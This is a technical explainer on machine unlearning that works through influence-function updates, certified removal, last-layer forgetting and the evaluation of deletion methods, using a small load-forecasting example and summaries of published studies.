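*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) offers a compromise that increases each sample's influence to account for the curvature lost when that sample is deleted. In the ten-day example, each day supplies a tenth of the Hessian, so the correction divides each day's influence by 0.9. This gives the exact effect of deleting one day, 1.11 MW. For two days, it gives 97.78 MW, which is closer than 98 MW to the correct 97.5 MW but still not exact, because it corrects for each deletion separately.

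### Computing the step without storing the Hessian

A model with $P$ parameters has a Hessian with $P^2$ entries. For a linear forecaster with 100 parameters, that is 10,000 numbers, which any computer can handle. For a network with a million parameters, it is a trillion numbers, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert the Hessian grows with $P^3$.

The update needs only one product of the inverse Hessian with a vector, however, and never the inverse itself. Writing $s$ for the step, the operator can solve

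$$H_R\,s = -\nabla L_R(\theta^o)$$

Xu and Teng solve equations of this kind with the conjugate gradient method. The method starts from a guess for $s$, measures how far $H_R s$ is from the right-hand side, and corrects the guess along one direction at a time. It chooses each new direction so that the correction does not undo the earlier ones. With exact arithmetic it finishes within $P$ rounds, but users commonly stop it much earlier, once the remaining error is small.

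Each round requires the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. Computing this product doesn't require writing out the Hessian. In the ten-day example, raising the forecast from 100 to 101 MW raises the remaining set's gradient from 40 to 56, so the Hessian times 1 is 16. The software that computes gradients for training can calculate the product directly, in one modified forward and backward pass through the model.

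These passes should cover the whole remaining set. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that conjugate gradient works poorly when each product comes from a different random batch, which is the practical option for large datasets. The common alternative adds up a long series of small corrections and can take thousands of iterations. Stopping early has the same effect as adding curvature in every direction, which shortens the step most where the loss is flattest. Their method speeds up the series with an approximation of the Hessian that takes little compute, and it usually converges in fewer than 200 iterations. A load forecaster is often small enough that these workarounds are unnecessary.

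### Where the update fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is close to quadratic, that training has reached a minimum, and that the Hessian has an inverse. These three assumptions fail for most neural networks. Small changes to the ten-day forecaster show what goes wrong in each case.

Suppose first that the forecaster stores a parameter $\varphi$ and returns $e^{\varphi}$ as its forecast. It can make the same positive forecasts as before, but its loss is no longer quadratic in its parameter. At 100 MW the remaining gradient is 4,000 and the Hessian is 164,000, so the step is −0.0244 and the forecast becomes 97.59 MW. The error is small because the step is small, and a second step would remove most of it. But for a large forget set or a sharply curved loss, one step can end far from the minimum.

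Suppose training stopped early, when the original forecaster was still at 103 MW. The update based on the remaining set still reaches 97.5 MW, but part of that 5.5 MW step finishes the training and only the rest removes data. The update based on the forget set now gives a step of −28/16 = −1.75 and a forecast of 101.25 MW. The two results differ because the forget-set version assumes that the gradients sum to zero, which is not yet true. Neither result is obviously wrong, since practitioners often stop training a network early to keep it from fitting noise, and they may not want a deletion request to undo that.

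The last problem arises when different parameters give the same forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $a + b$. Any pair that sums to 97.5 fits the remaining days equally well. The Hessian has 16 in all four positions and is singular, meaning it has no inverse, because raising $a$ while lowering $b$ by the same amount does not change the loss. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the diagonal so that an inverse exists. Damping also shortens the step, so the forecast stops short of 97.5 MW, at 97.58 MW with λ = 1 and 98 MW with λ = 8.

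A network's loss can also curve downward in some directions, where a Newton step can increase it. Many researchers therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which omits the curvature due to the network's own nonlinearity and never curves downward for the usual losses. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues stress that a damped inverse gives a substitute direction, whose result may differ from the change retraining would make.

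### What influence estimates measure in a network

The standard account of these failures is still Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They trained a range of models, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the influence estimate with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression. For networks they split the disagreement into five parts:

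1. Retraining starts from the original random parameters, but the estimate starts from the trained ones, and the two can end at different minima.
2. Damping holds the estimate close to the original parameters.
3. The original network has not finished training.
4. The estimate treats the model's response to deletion as a straight line.
5. The solver finds only an approximate step.

The first three accounted for most of the gap. On a small set of handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across five networks, so the estimates were nearly useless as predictions of retraining. But they correlated at 0.81 or better with what Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one raises the loss on the deleted sample while penalizing any change in the network's other predictions and in its parameters.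 They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate this response rather than the effect of retraining.

That conclusion is more reassuring for finding mislabelled training data, the kind of use Bae and colleagues had in mind, than for deletion. The penalty pulls the network back toward the original model's predictions, which the forget set helped to shape. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more data, which is a problem for an operator deleting a month of readings.

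Later work on large models mostly accepts this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian and described its estimates as approximations to the same response function. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence as a trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without that sentence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

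In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) found that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence estimates in a controlled classification test. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared their estimates with models retrained on random halves of the training data, and found a rank correlation of about 0.5 in many settings, rising to 0.6 when they averaged estimates over several networks. These figures look much better than Bae and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Deleting a single example changes a network so little that the randomness of training can hide the effect, whereas Wang, Nguyen and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over repeated training runs. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimated changes are the right size, which deletion requires.

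The Hessian may be avoidable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence by sampling parameters near the trained ones, and reports results that match the best classical methods. The method attributes a model's behaviour to its training data but does not remove the influence of any sample.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions pick out the right training data in GPT-2-type language models. They removed sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, retrained the model, and kept only the test cases that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. For each case, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of those sentences contained the construction, while the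 best figure for facts was 35%. Many of the other sentences were more loosely relevant, for example because they mentioned one of the two names in a fact. This is decent evidence that the scores carry information about where a behaviour came from. It also suggests that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on far more sentences than those that state it, so it would be hard to draw up a forget set for deleting that fact.

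McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) apply the update itself to language models in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, using the forget-set version with a damped, approximate Gauss-Newton Hessian. On a benchmark of invented authors, a single step brought the model closer than earlier methods did to one trained without the deleted facts, and did less damage to its other answers. They give no guarantee of matching retraining, and say they address the case of a developer restricting a model's outputs, which does not cover people withdrawing their data.

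Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues applied the influence step more indirectly. They used it to alter training images, then briefly trained an image classifier on the altered images to try to remove a random forget set. The method failed in all three of their main runs, producing models further from the retrained model than two existing methods did. This result counts mainly against applying the step through images, since the researchers did not test adding it directly to the parameters.

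### Certified removal for linear models

Guo and colleagues address these problems by staying with linear models, trained with a convex loss and a penalty on large parameters, and proving a bound on how much influence the removed samples still have after the update. They call this guarantee certified removal and define it with the (ε, δ) comparison between unlearned and retrained models described earlier.

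As the 97.51 MW forecast showed, getting very close to the retrained parameters does not satisfy that definition. Even a tiny difference can identify a customer. If an input is nonzero for only one customer, the penalty makes its weight exactly zero in a model trained without that customer's data, so a weight of 0.001 reveals that the customer was in the data.

To hide what the update leaves behind, Guo and colleagues draw a random noise vector $b$ before training and add the term $b \cdot \theta$ to the loss. When a deletion request comes, they take the Newton step and bound the remaining gradient $u$, which would be zero at the exact minimum. The unlearned parameters exactly minimize the loss with noise $b - u$ instead of $b$. If $u$ is small compared with the typical size of $b$, then $b$ and $b - u$ are almost equally likely, so nobody can tell with much confidence whether a model came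 from unlearning or from retraining.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation about 4.4 times the largest $u$ it has to hide. In the ten-day example, stopping at 98 MW leaves a gradient of 8, which requires a standard deviation of roughly 35. That is enough noise to move the original forecast by about 1.75 MW, to hide an error of only 0.5 MW. The exact update leaves a gradient of zero. Guo and colleagues note that squared error therefore achieves ε = 0 without noise, so a linear load forecaster can have the guarantee with no noise added to its forecasts.

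With other losses, each deletion leaves some gradient behind. The bounds on these leftover gradients add up, and the operator has to retrain when the total exceeds the budget, which is the amount the noise can mask. Unusual samples use up more of the budget. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, the oddly shaped digits needed the largest updates, and a load forecaster would probably also need larger updates to remove holidays and storms. Deleting samples in one batch is faster, but the worst-case bound then grows with the square of the batch size.

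Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on other images. Setting up the classifiers to support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion was more than 250 times faster than retraining (0.48 seconds compared with 124), but this saved only about two minutes per request. As with SISA, accuracy is lower even before the first deletion.

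A second Newton step can reduce the noise needed. For logistic regression with about as many input variables as samples, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that if both grow a hundredfold, the error after one step falls about tenfold and the error after two steps about a thousandfold.

### Forgetting only in the last layer

A linear forecaster may not be accurate enough, and certified removal does not cover networks with non-convex losses. Xu and Teng's answer is to build a network in which only a linear part has to forget:

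1. Split the data into a part that nobody will need to delete and a part that contains customers' records.
2. Train a network on the first part in the ordinary way.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen layers now act as a feature extractor, which turns weather, calendar and load inputs into a list of numbers.
4. Fit the last layer to the customers' records by least squares, solving for its parameters directly instead of by gradient descent.

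The last layer is a linear forecaster that takes the extracted features as inputs and is trained on squared error. The Newton update is therefore exact, and the number of features determines the size of the Hessian.

This works only if there is data for the feature extractor that violates nobody's privacy and contains no errors. The extracted features must also be linearly independent over the samples used, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, the Hessian will be singular. Xu and Teng therefore avoid ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in the second-to-last layer because it could make a feature zero for every remaining sample.

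The deletion is exact only when compared with a retrained model that keeps the same frozen extractor and refits the last layer, just as SISA's retrained model keeps the same shards. A network trained on all the remaining data could learn better features, but the operator gives up that possibility from the start.

Wu, Hashemi and Srinivasa criticize Guo and colleagues, arguing that adjusting only the final linear layer does not remove a sample's characteristics, because the network learned its features from data that included the sample. This objection is correct for any network whose earlier layers were trained on the deleted data. It does not apply when those layers were trained without that data, as Xu and Teng assume and as was the case in Guo and colleagues' photograph test.

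Where no harmless data is available, Guo and colleagues propose training the extractor with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one sample can affect the result. The total ε is then the sum of the extractor's ε and the last layer's. With a total ε of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2% accuracy on images of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Both would be poor results for reading house numbers, so strong privacy still greatly reduces accuracy, even with this method.

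A grid operator can satisfy the assumption about privacy more easily than the one about errors. Regional load totals and weather records are often public, and an extractor could learn daily and seasonal patterns from them. But no one can be sure that years of historical data contain no readings from a faulty meter. If faulty readings turn up in the extractor's training data, updating the last layer will not remove their influence, and the operator has to retrain the extractor.

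## What deletion costs in performance and how methods are compared

A model can get worse after deletion for two reasons. It has less data to learn from, or less representative data, which would also lower the performance of a retrained model. An approximate method can also do damage that retraining would not. The drop in score from the original model to the retrained model measures the effect of losing the data, and the further drop from the retrained model to the unlearned model measures the damage done by the method. An operator can reduce that damage by choosing a better method, but complete deletion always includes the effect of losing the data.

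Mirlach and colleagues report all three scores for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One of the methods they tested is fine-tuning, which takes the original model and continues training it on the remaining set alone. These are their average test accuracies over three runs, in per cent, with the costs worked out from them:

| Share deleted | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuned | Data cost | Method cost | Total drop |
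|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.20 | 94.34 | 90.90 | −0.14 | 3.44 | 3.30 |
| 10% | 94.29 | 93.81 | 90.23 | 0.48 | 3.58 | 4.06 |
| 50% | 94.17 | 90.31 | 88.10 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning does less harm when half the data is deleted than when 1% is. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original would give the opposite impression, because performance drops nearly twice as much at 50%. Most of that drop comes from losing the data, while at 1% the whole drop comes from the method.

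A low method cost can mean that deletion is incomplete, because a method that leaves some of the deleted data's influence in place also keeps some of its benefit. In the ten-day example, the update with the full-data Hessian gives a forecast of 98 MW, while retraining gives 97.5 MW. On a test set with equal numbers of 90 MW and 110 MW days, the update's MSE is 104, compared with 100 for the original forecast and 106.25 for the retrained one. The data cost is therefore 6.25 and the method cost is −2.25, which is negative only because the update has not fully removed the deleted data's influence.

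Removing data can also improve performance if that data was harming the model. In *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, Vedernikov (2026) studied models that judge from video how engaged a person looks, a task with noisy and subjective labels. He ranked the people in the training data by how badly the model fitted their clips, then removed the worst three. On one dataset, accuracy was 68.91% for the original model, 70.49% after approximate unlearning and 70.68% after retraining. Unlearning looks like a pure gain of 1.58 points when compared with the original model, but retraining gained slightly more, at 1.77 points.

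Vedernikov summarizes this as the share of retraining's gain that unlearning recovers:

$$\frac{\text{unlearned} - \text{original}}{\text{retrained} - \text{original}} = \frac{1.58}{1.77} \approx 89\%$$

Brief fine-tuning on the remaining people recovered only 37%. The ratio is a sensible way to use all three scores, but it is meaningless when retraining doesn't improve the model and unstable when the improvement is small. The evaluation had 1,071 clips, so the gain from retraining was 19 clips and the gain from unlearning was 17.

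### When forgetting must raise other errors

The method cost depends partly on how closely the forget set resembles the remaining set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, measure the resemblance with a number they call κ (kappa). Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the average loss on the remaining set, and $g_f$ the gradient of the average loss on the forget set. Then

$$\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f$$

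A small training step that lowers the loss on the remaining set also lowers the loss on the forget set if κ is positive, and raises it if κ is negative. The more similar the two sets are, the more similar their gradients and the higher κ is. Because gradients depend on the current parameters, κ changes during unlearning.

Their method, HAMU (hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning), takes many small steps. Each step $s$ has to raise the forget set's loss by at least a chosen amount $Q$ without exceeding a length $R$. Among the steps that qualify, the method picks the one that is best for the remaining set:

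$$\text{minimize } g_r \cdot s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot s \ge Q, \quad \lVert s \rVert \le R$$

The most that a step of length $R$ can raise the forget set's loss is $R\lVert g_f\rVert$. Write $q$ for the share of this maximum that the operator asks for, so $q = Q / (R\lVert g_f\rVert)$. The two thresholds that Chen and colleagues derive are then

$$\kappa_1 = -q\,\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert \qquad\qquad \kappa_2 = \sqrt{1-q^2}\;\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert$$

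When $\kappa$ is at or below $\kappa_1$, ordinary training on the remaining set already raises the forget set's loss fast enough. When $\kappa$ is between $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, the method has to mix in some of the forget set's gradient, but can do so without raising the remaining set's loss. Above $\kappa_2$, every step that raises the forget set's loss fast enough also raises the remaining set's loss.

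Angles make the second threshold easier to see. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, roughly the default in their experiments. A step that achieves half the maximum rise must point within 60° of $g_f$. A step that does not raise the remaining set's loss must point at least 90° away from $g_r$. If the two gradients are less than 30° apart, no direction meets both conditions. Requiring less forgetting per step lowers this 30° threshold, so whether damage is "unavoidable" depends on the chosen rate of forgetting.

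The ten-day example has only one parameter, so the gradients point either the same way or opposite ways. At the original forecast of 100 MW, the average gradient is 5 on the remaining days and −20 on the deleted days, and κ is −100. Lowering the forecast reduces the average error on the remaining days and raises it on the deleted ones. At 97.5 MW, the retrained value, the gradient on the remaining days is zero, so κ is also zero and the forecaster crosses the threshold. At 95 MW the gradients are −5 and −30, so κ is 150, and lowering the forecast further raises the average error on both groups.

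This suggests that much of the damage κ predicts comes from forgetting more than retraining would. Chen and colleagues count a higher loss on the forget set as better forgetting, without using a retrained model as the target. In one of their language-model tests, the remaining set contained paraphrases of the deleted text. The average κ was 0.00061, compared with 0.00040 without the paraphrases, as expected. But a model retrained on the paraphrases would still know what they say, so complete deletion would not require a model to do badly on the original text.

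κ does not capture the data cost. When the forecast moves from 100 to 97.5 MW, the MSE on the remaining days falls from 100 to 93.75, while the MSE on the test set rises from 100 to 106.25. The loss on the remaining days is a training loss, which retraining always minimizes.

Similarity can push the two performance losses in opposite directions. If an operator deletes some ordinary weekdays, the forget set closely resembles the remaining set and κ will tend to be high, but retraining loses little because hundreds of other weekdays contain the same patterns. Deleting every public holiday will tend to give a lower κ, but the retrained model then has no holidays to learn from.

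The experiments support κ as a measure of similarity. Chen and colleagues started with one whole class of CIFAR-10 images as the forget set, then replaced a growing share of it with images from all the classes. The estimated κ rose almost linearly with that share, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.986 for two versions of their method. When the forget set was one whole class, their method and one of the older methods improved both losses. At a share of 75%, only their method could improve either loss noticeably without worsening the other. When the forget set was fully mixed, even the version built to guarantee forgetting raised the loss on the remaining set.

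An operator could use κ as a warning before or during unlearning, and HAMU stops when κ passes $\kappa_2$. In one run it stopped slightly late, after performance had begun to fall, probably because the calculation assumes the loss changes linearly over each step. The warning also applies only to small steps from the current parameters. A larger change might lead to a better model that small steps would not reach.

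### Comparing methods fairly

A trade-off curve plots forgetting against performance, with a point for each setting of a method. Mirlach and colleagues drew such curves by varying the weight each method gives to the remaining set, from 0.1 to 0.9. On CIFAR-10, several methods fell in much the same region of the plot. On a harder image dataset with 200 classes, many methods could forget more only by losing test accuracy, while their own method stayed fairly stable.

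Curves are the most informative of the usual comparisons, because a single point may reflect a badly chosen setting. But they show only the two quantities on their axes. Mirlach and colleagues measure forgetting by how much a membership attack's success differs between the unlearned model and the retrained one, so forgetting too much counts as an error. Chen and colleagues plot the rise in the forget set's loss, so a method that forgets too much looks better. They also ran every method at the same learning rate, which may suit some methods better than others.

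Many papers report a single number, such as the average gap from the retrained model. Mirlach and colleagues average four gaps: accuracy on the remaining set, on the forget set and on the test set, and the success of the attack. With 10% of the data deleted, the gaps for the original model are 0, 5.72, 0.48 and 9.31 points, for an average of 3.88. Fine-tuning averages 2.79 and the best method 1.46. The original model's average is low even though it has forgotten nothing, because two of the four gaps measure accuracy on data outside the forget set.

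The average also depends on the attack used and how much data is deleted. With 1% deleted, Mirlach and colleagues' own method had the smallest average gap, 1.21. When they replaced the attack with a simpler one based only on the model's loss, a different method came first. Another method, designed to reduce conflicts between the two gradients, scored 17.59 with 1% deleted, far worse than doing nothing. With 50% deleted, it scored 1.77, which was second best. An operator may therefore be able to infer very little about how methods rank at one deletion rate from their ranking at another.

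Another way to get a single number is to multiply a forgetting score by a performance score, so that a method has to do reasonably well on both. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, do this for language models with a score they call S-Unlearning. For general knowledge they use a multiple-choice test with four options, on which guessing gets 25%. They rescale accuracy $R$ so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

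$$\bar{R} = \frac{R - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

Anything below chance counts as 0. They then multiply this score by a similar one, $\bar{U}$, for how little the model knows about a dangerous subject.

Four models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning, because they already got many of the dangerous questions wrong. Those wrong answers raise the product just as forgetting caused by a method would. Very different results can also have the same product. A model with $\bar{U} = 0.9$ and $\bar{R} = 0.4$ scores 0.36, as does one with $\bar{U} = 0.4$ and $\bar{R} = 0.9$. The first has forgotten almost everything dangerous and lost much of its general knowledge, and the second has done neither.

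Multiplying the two factors exposes a collapse in general knowledge better than averaging them, because an average can still look respectable when one factor is near zero. Atil and colleagues' own method scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B, and an older method scored 0.00 on Mistral 7B. In both cases, general knowledge had almost certainly fallen to about the level of guessing, since the other factor would reach zero only if the model got nearly every dangerous question right.

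### Performance at matched forgetting

Any method can keep more performance by forgetting less, so a fairer test compares methods' performance at the same level of forgetting. Wu and colleagues did this in the September 2026 study in which they altered training images along influence directions. They found that the altered images could not delete data, and they also tested whether the images could protect performance while another method did the deleting.

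They started every run from the same partly unlearned CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same forgetting objective and 40 further updates. The control added a small term for the error on ordinary remaining images. The test version used altered remaining images in the same term. Before comparing the results, Wu and colleagues fixed what would count as success:

1. Accuracy on the forget set had to be within 0.25 percentage points of the control's.
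2. Accuracy on the remaining set and the test set could not fall, and at least one performance measure had to improve.
3. A membership statistic could not move further from its value for the retrained model.

In the first run, the control and the altered images produced nearly the same forgetting, with forget-set accuracies of 99.64% and 99.66%. The altered images raised test accuracy by 0.03 points (3 of 10,000 images) but lowered accuracy on the remaining set by 0.018 points (8 of 45,000 images), so they failed. These differences are too small to reasonably call a harm or a benefit, but computing the alterations took almost a minute.

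Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two more pairs of random seeds for the starting model and forget set. One of these runs passed. In the other, the altered images raised accuracy by 1.36 points on the remaining set and 1.37 points on the test set, which most papers would report as a clear improvement. But the method achieved these gains by moving away from complete deletion. The membership statistic moved 2.14 points further from the retrained model's value, and the average gap from the retrained model grew by 0.168 points.

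One pass in three is weak evidence either way. Wu and colleagues say that three seeds are too few to distinguish a small real effect from noise, and that the altered images did not reliably beat the ordinary ones. The more useful lesson is that comparing accuracy alone would have picked the wrong run as the best.

Matching methods by how much they forget can also mislead if they have all forgotten too little. In the first run, the two versions had forgotten equally, but both still classified more than 99.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 94.58% for the retrained model. A comparison at that level shows which method loses less performance for a small amount of forgetting, but the order might change closer to the retrained model's level. An operator should match methods at the level of forgetting it needs, and on more than one measure.

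These comparisons are useful only if the evaluation code is correct. On a second dataset, Wu and colleagues found that the published code for one method left out a scaling step used in the model's training. The original model's accuracy was 57.59% with the step and 12.28% without it. Restoring the step during unlearning raised the method's test accuracy from 26.62% to 55.57%, a larger change than any choice of method produced. The same mistake is easy to make with a load forecaster, because its inputs are usually scaled temperatures and loads.

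### Losses that average scores miss

An average over test cases can stay steady while the model fails on particular kinds of cases or at the task it is used for, as in the 20% rise in generator cost that Xu and Teng report. In the simplest example, the failure is confined to a small group. Suppose a forecasting model has a MAPE of 3% on 355 ordinary days and 5% on 10 holidays. After a deletion, the error on ordinary days is unchanged, but the holiday error triples to 15%. The MAPE for the year rises only from 3.05% to 3.33%. An operator who looked only at that figure might accept the new model and then be badly short of power at the next holiday.

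Within each group, the accuracy lost by removing data can be separated from the accuracy lost through the unlearning method. If the forget set contained most of the holidays, a retrained model would also forecast holidays badly, and a better unlearning method would not help. If the retrained model still forecasts holidays well but the unlearned model does not, the method caused the loss. With only 10 holidays, both estimates will be rough, so the operator may need to pool several years.

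Removing the data a model fits worst is especially risky for small groups, because the model may fit unusual people as poorly as faulty records. Vedernikov acknowledges that people with a high training loss may be atypical rather than mislabelled. When he removed five people instead of three, the gain from retraining fell from 1.77 to 1.49 points on one dataset and from 1.46 to 1.24 on the other, and he suggests that the larger removal may have discarded useful variety. But he measured overall accuracy, so the gain could hide a loss among people who resemble those removed.

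These studies provide little direct evidence on subgroups. The evidence is better on reasoning, where a language model has to combine several facts or steps. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three language models, asking about each deleted fact directly and through six forms of indirect reasoning. For example, if the deleted fact is a person's country of citizenship, an indirect question might ask which continent that country is in. They scored forgetting as the share of the original model's accuracy that was lost.

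The amount of forgetting depended heavily on the type of question. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method removed 63.5% of the accuracy on questions that require following a chain of facts, but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from something being false. Some methods made the model more accurate on certain types of question. Methods compared "at matched forgetting" using only direct questions may therefore differ greatly in how much forgetting they cause on other types.

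The method that forgot the most also did the most damage to reasoning. On facts taken from Wikidata, PALU, which makes the model less certain of the first words of an answer, scored 93.0% for forgetting but left Llama with only 49.9% of its original score on a general reasoning test. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, left it with 99.2% of that score but produced little forgetting. No method did well on all three of forgetting, reasoning and resistance to recovery.

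Resistance to recovery matters when comparing methods because apparent forgetting can make a trade-off look better than it is. After gradient ascent on Llama, Qian and colleagues stored the parameters at lower precision, which adds no information. The model then answered 85.7% of the direct questions it had seemed to forget. Gradient ascent had reduced the model's performance but left most of the knowledge in place.

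A language model wrote the indirect questions and another checked them, so some may have shortcuts or flaws. Without a retrained model to compare with, nobody can say how much of the lost reasoning came from removing the data and how much from the unlearning method. But removing a few facts from a huge training set should hardly affect general reasoning, so the method probably caused most of a 50% loss.

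Ordinary scores can miss this kind of damage. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. Another model judged three times whether each chain of reasoning was valid and supported by the evidence, and the researchers used the majority verdict. Every unlearning method that changed the model's parameters reduced the share of valid reasoning on every group of questions tested.

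The clearest case was a method that perturbs the model's internal activity while it reasons. On one model, accuracy on the retained questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.8%, but the reasoning often broke down into repeated words such as "wait". A language-model judge can make mistakes about subtle reasoning, but this failure is easy to recognize. Li and colleagues' method preserves reasoning better by adjusting the model's activity as it answers. However, it doesn't change the parameters, so it restricts what the model reveals without removing the influence of the deleted data.

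### Unlearning inside an agent

An agent is a language model that can also use tools and keep notes between tasks. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning results for a model on its own carry over to an agent built on it. They used facts about 200 invented authors, with 200 questions about the authors the model was meant to forget and 3,800 about the rest. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

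The comparison covered three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the remaining set. KL minimization also raises the error on the forget set, but keeps the model's outputs on the remaining set close to the original's. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses the answers to be deleted as examples of what the model should not say. The complete agent could also search a fixed set of local web pages and read from a stored memory.

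| Model | Method | Forget F1, model alone | Retain F1, model alone | Forget F1, full agent | Retain F1, full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 49.8 | 50.2 | – | – |
| | Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| | KL minimization | 47.9 | 50.4 | 19.1 | 28.5 |
| | NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 43.6 | 43.4 | – | – |
| | Gradient difference | 20.9 | 32.0 | 14.5 | 45.3 |
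| | KL minimization | 16.8 | 19.1 | 36.9 | 63.0 |
| | NPO | 21.9 | 24.7 | 18.3 | 52.8 |

On Llama alone, NPO cut the forget score by 22.8 points and the retain score by 15.8, while gradient difference cut them by 6.3 and 1.5. NPO therefore lost 0.69 points of retained performance for each point of forgetting, and gradient difference lost 0.24. The lower ratio is weak evidence for gradient difference, because that method produced very little forgetting and its ratio might rise if it ran for longer. On Qwen, the two methods happened to produce almost equal forgetting, which allows a rough matched comparison. Gradient difference kept a retain score of 32.0 and NPO kept 24.7, so the evidence there favours gradient difference.

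The results for the model alone did not predict the full agent's results well. On Qwen, KL minimization had the lowest forget score of the three methods when the model worked alone, but the highest in the full agent. Its retain score rose even more, from 19.1 alone to 63.0 in the full agent. Once the agent had its memory, it could still access much of what had seemed lost.

The memory may not have brought back the deleted facts. Lin and colleagues interpret the higher forget scores as a sign that it did, but they also say the memory and web pages contain no record of the forgotten entity. An answer can score higher on word overlap just by sharing common words with the reference, so some of the rise may come from better-formed wrong answers.

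Unlearning also seems to have affected how the agents worked. With search but no memory, Llama used the search tool on more than 97% of the retained questions after gradient difference or KL minimization, but on only 48.5% after NPO. Qwen returned an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of questions, depending on the method and the question set. An empty answer gets a forget score of zero, so an agent that fails to answer can look like one that has forgotten perfectly. With search added, the average forget score fell from 29.7 to 12.9, but the average retain score fell slightly more, from 34.9 to 17.3.

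Lin and colleagues did not report scores for the original models with memory and search, so we cannot tell how much of this came from unlearning. An 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at using this search tool even without unlearning. Finding out would require testing the original model, a retrained model and the unlearned model with the same tools.

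## Reweighting the remaining data to hold performance

Retraining normally gives every remaining sample the same weight. If a deletion removes two of five high-demand days, the operator can instead compensate by giving the other three more weight. Xu and Teng use this idea in performance-aware unlearning (PAMU), which removes the forget set from the training loss entirely, then reweights the remaining samples to keep test error down.

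Weighting training samples unequally can improve load forecasts even when no data has been deleted. In *Improving Load Forecasting Performance via Sample Reweighting*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set the weights during training using each sample's gradient and influence function. This improved accuracy for linear models and two kinds of neural network. So if accuracy improves after deletion and reweighting, the reweighting has not necessarily repaired the damage caused by the deletion.

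### One sample's effect on the test loss

Write $T(\theta)$ for the average loss on the test set. It can differ from the training loss, so an operator can train a forecaster on MSE and choose weights that protect its MAPE. Give each remaining sample $i$ a weight $w_i$. The Newton update for the weighted loss is

$$\theta(w) - \theta^o \approx -\Big(\sum_i w_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\theta^o)\Big)^{-1} \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta^o)$$

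where both sums run over the remaining set. A small change in the parameters changes the test loss by roughly its slope times the change:

$$T(\theta(w)) - T(\theta^o) \approx \nabla T(\theta^o) \cdot (\theta(w) - \theta^o)$$

The weights appear both in the sum of gradients and inside the inverse, which makes this hard to minimize directly. Xu and Teng simplify it by setting the weights inside the inverse to 1, which is reasonable while all the weights stay close to 1. The predicted change in test loss then becomes a simple weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i e_i$, in which each sample has a fixed effect:

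$$e_i = -\nabla T(\theta^o)^{\top} H_R^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^o)$$

Giving sample $i$ more weight should raise the test loss if $e_i$ is positive and lower it if $e_i$ is negative. The product of $H_R^{-1}$ and the test gradient is the same for every sample, so the operator solves for it once with the conjugate gradient method. Each sample's effect then takes only one more dot product.

Suppose demand has grown slightly since the ten training days, so that the test set has equal numbers of 92 MW and 112 MW days. The original forecast of 100 MW has an MSE of 104 on these days. Deleting two 110 MW days lowers the forecast to 97.5 MW and raises the MSE to 120.25.

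At 100 MW, the test gradient is the average of 16 and −24, which is −4, so a higher forecast would reduce the error. The remaining set's Hessian is 16. A 90 MW day has a gradient of 20, so its effect is 4 × 20/16 = 5, and a 110 MW day has an effect of −5. With all weights at 1, the effects of the five low days and three high days add up to 25 − 15 = 10, so the method predicts that deletion will raise the MSE by 10. The actual rise is 16.25. The linear estimate misses the other 6.25 because it ignores the curvature of the test loss.

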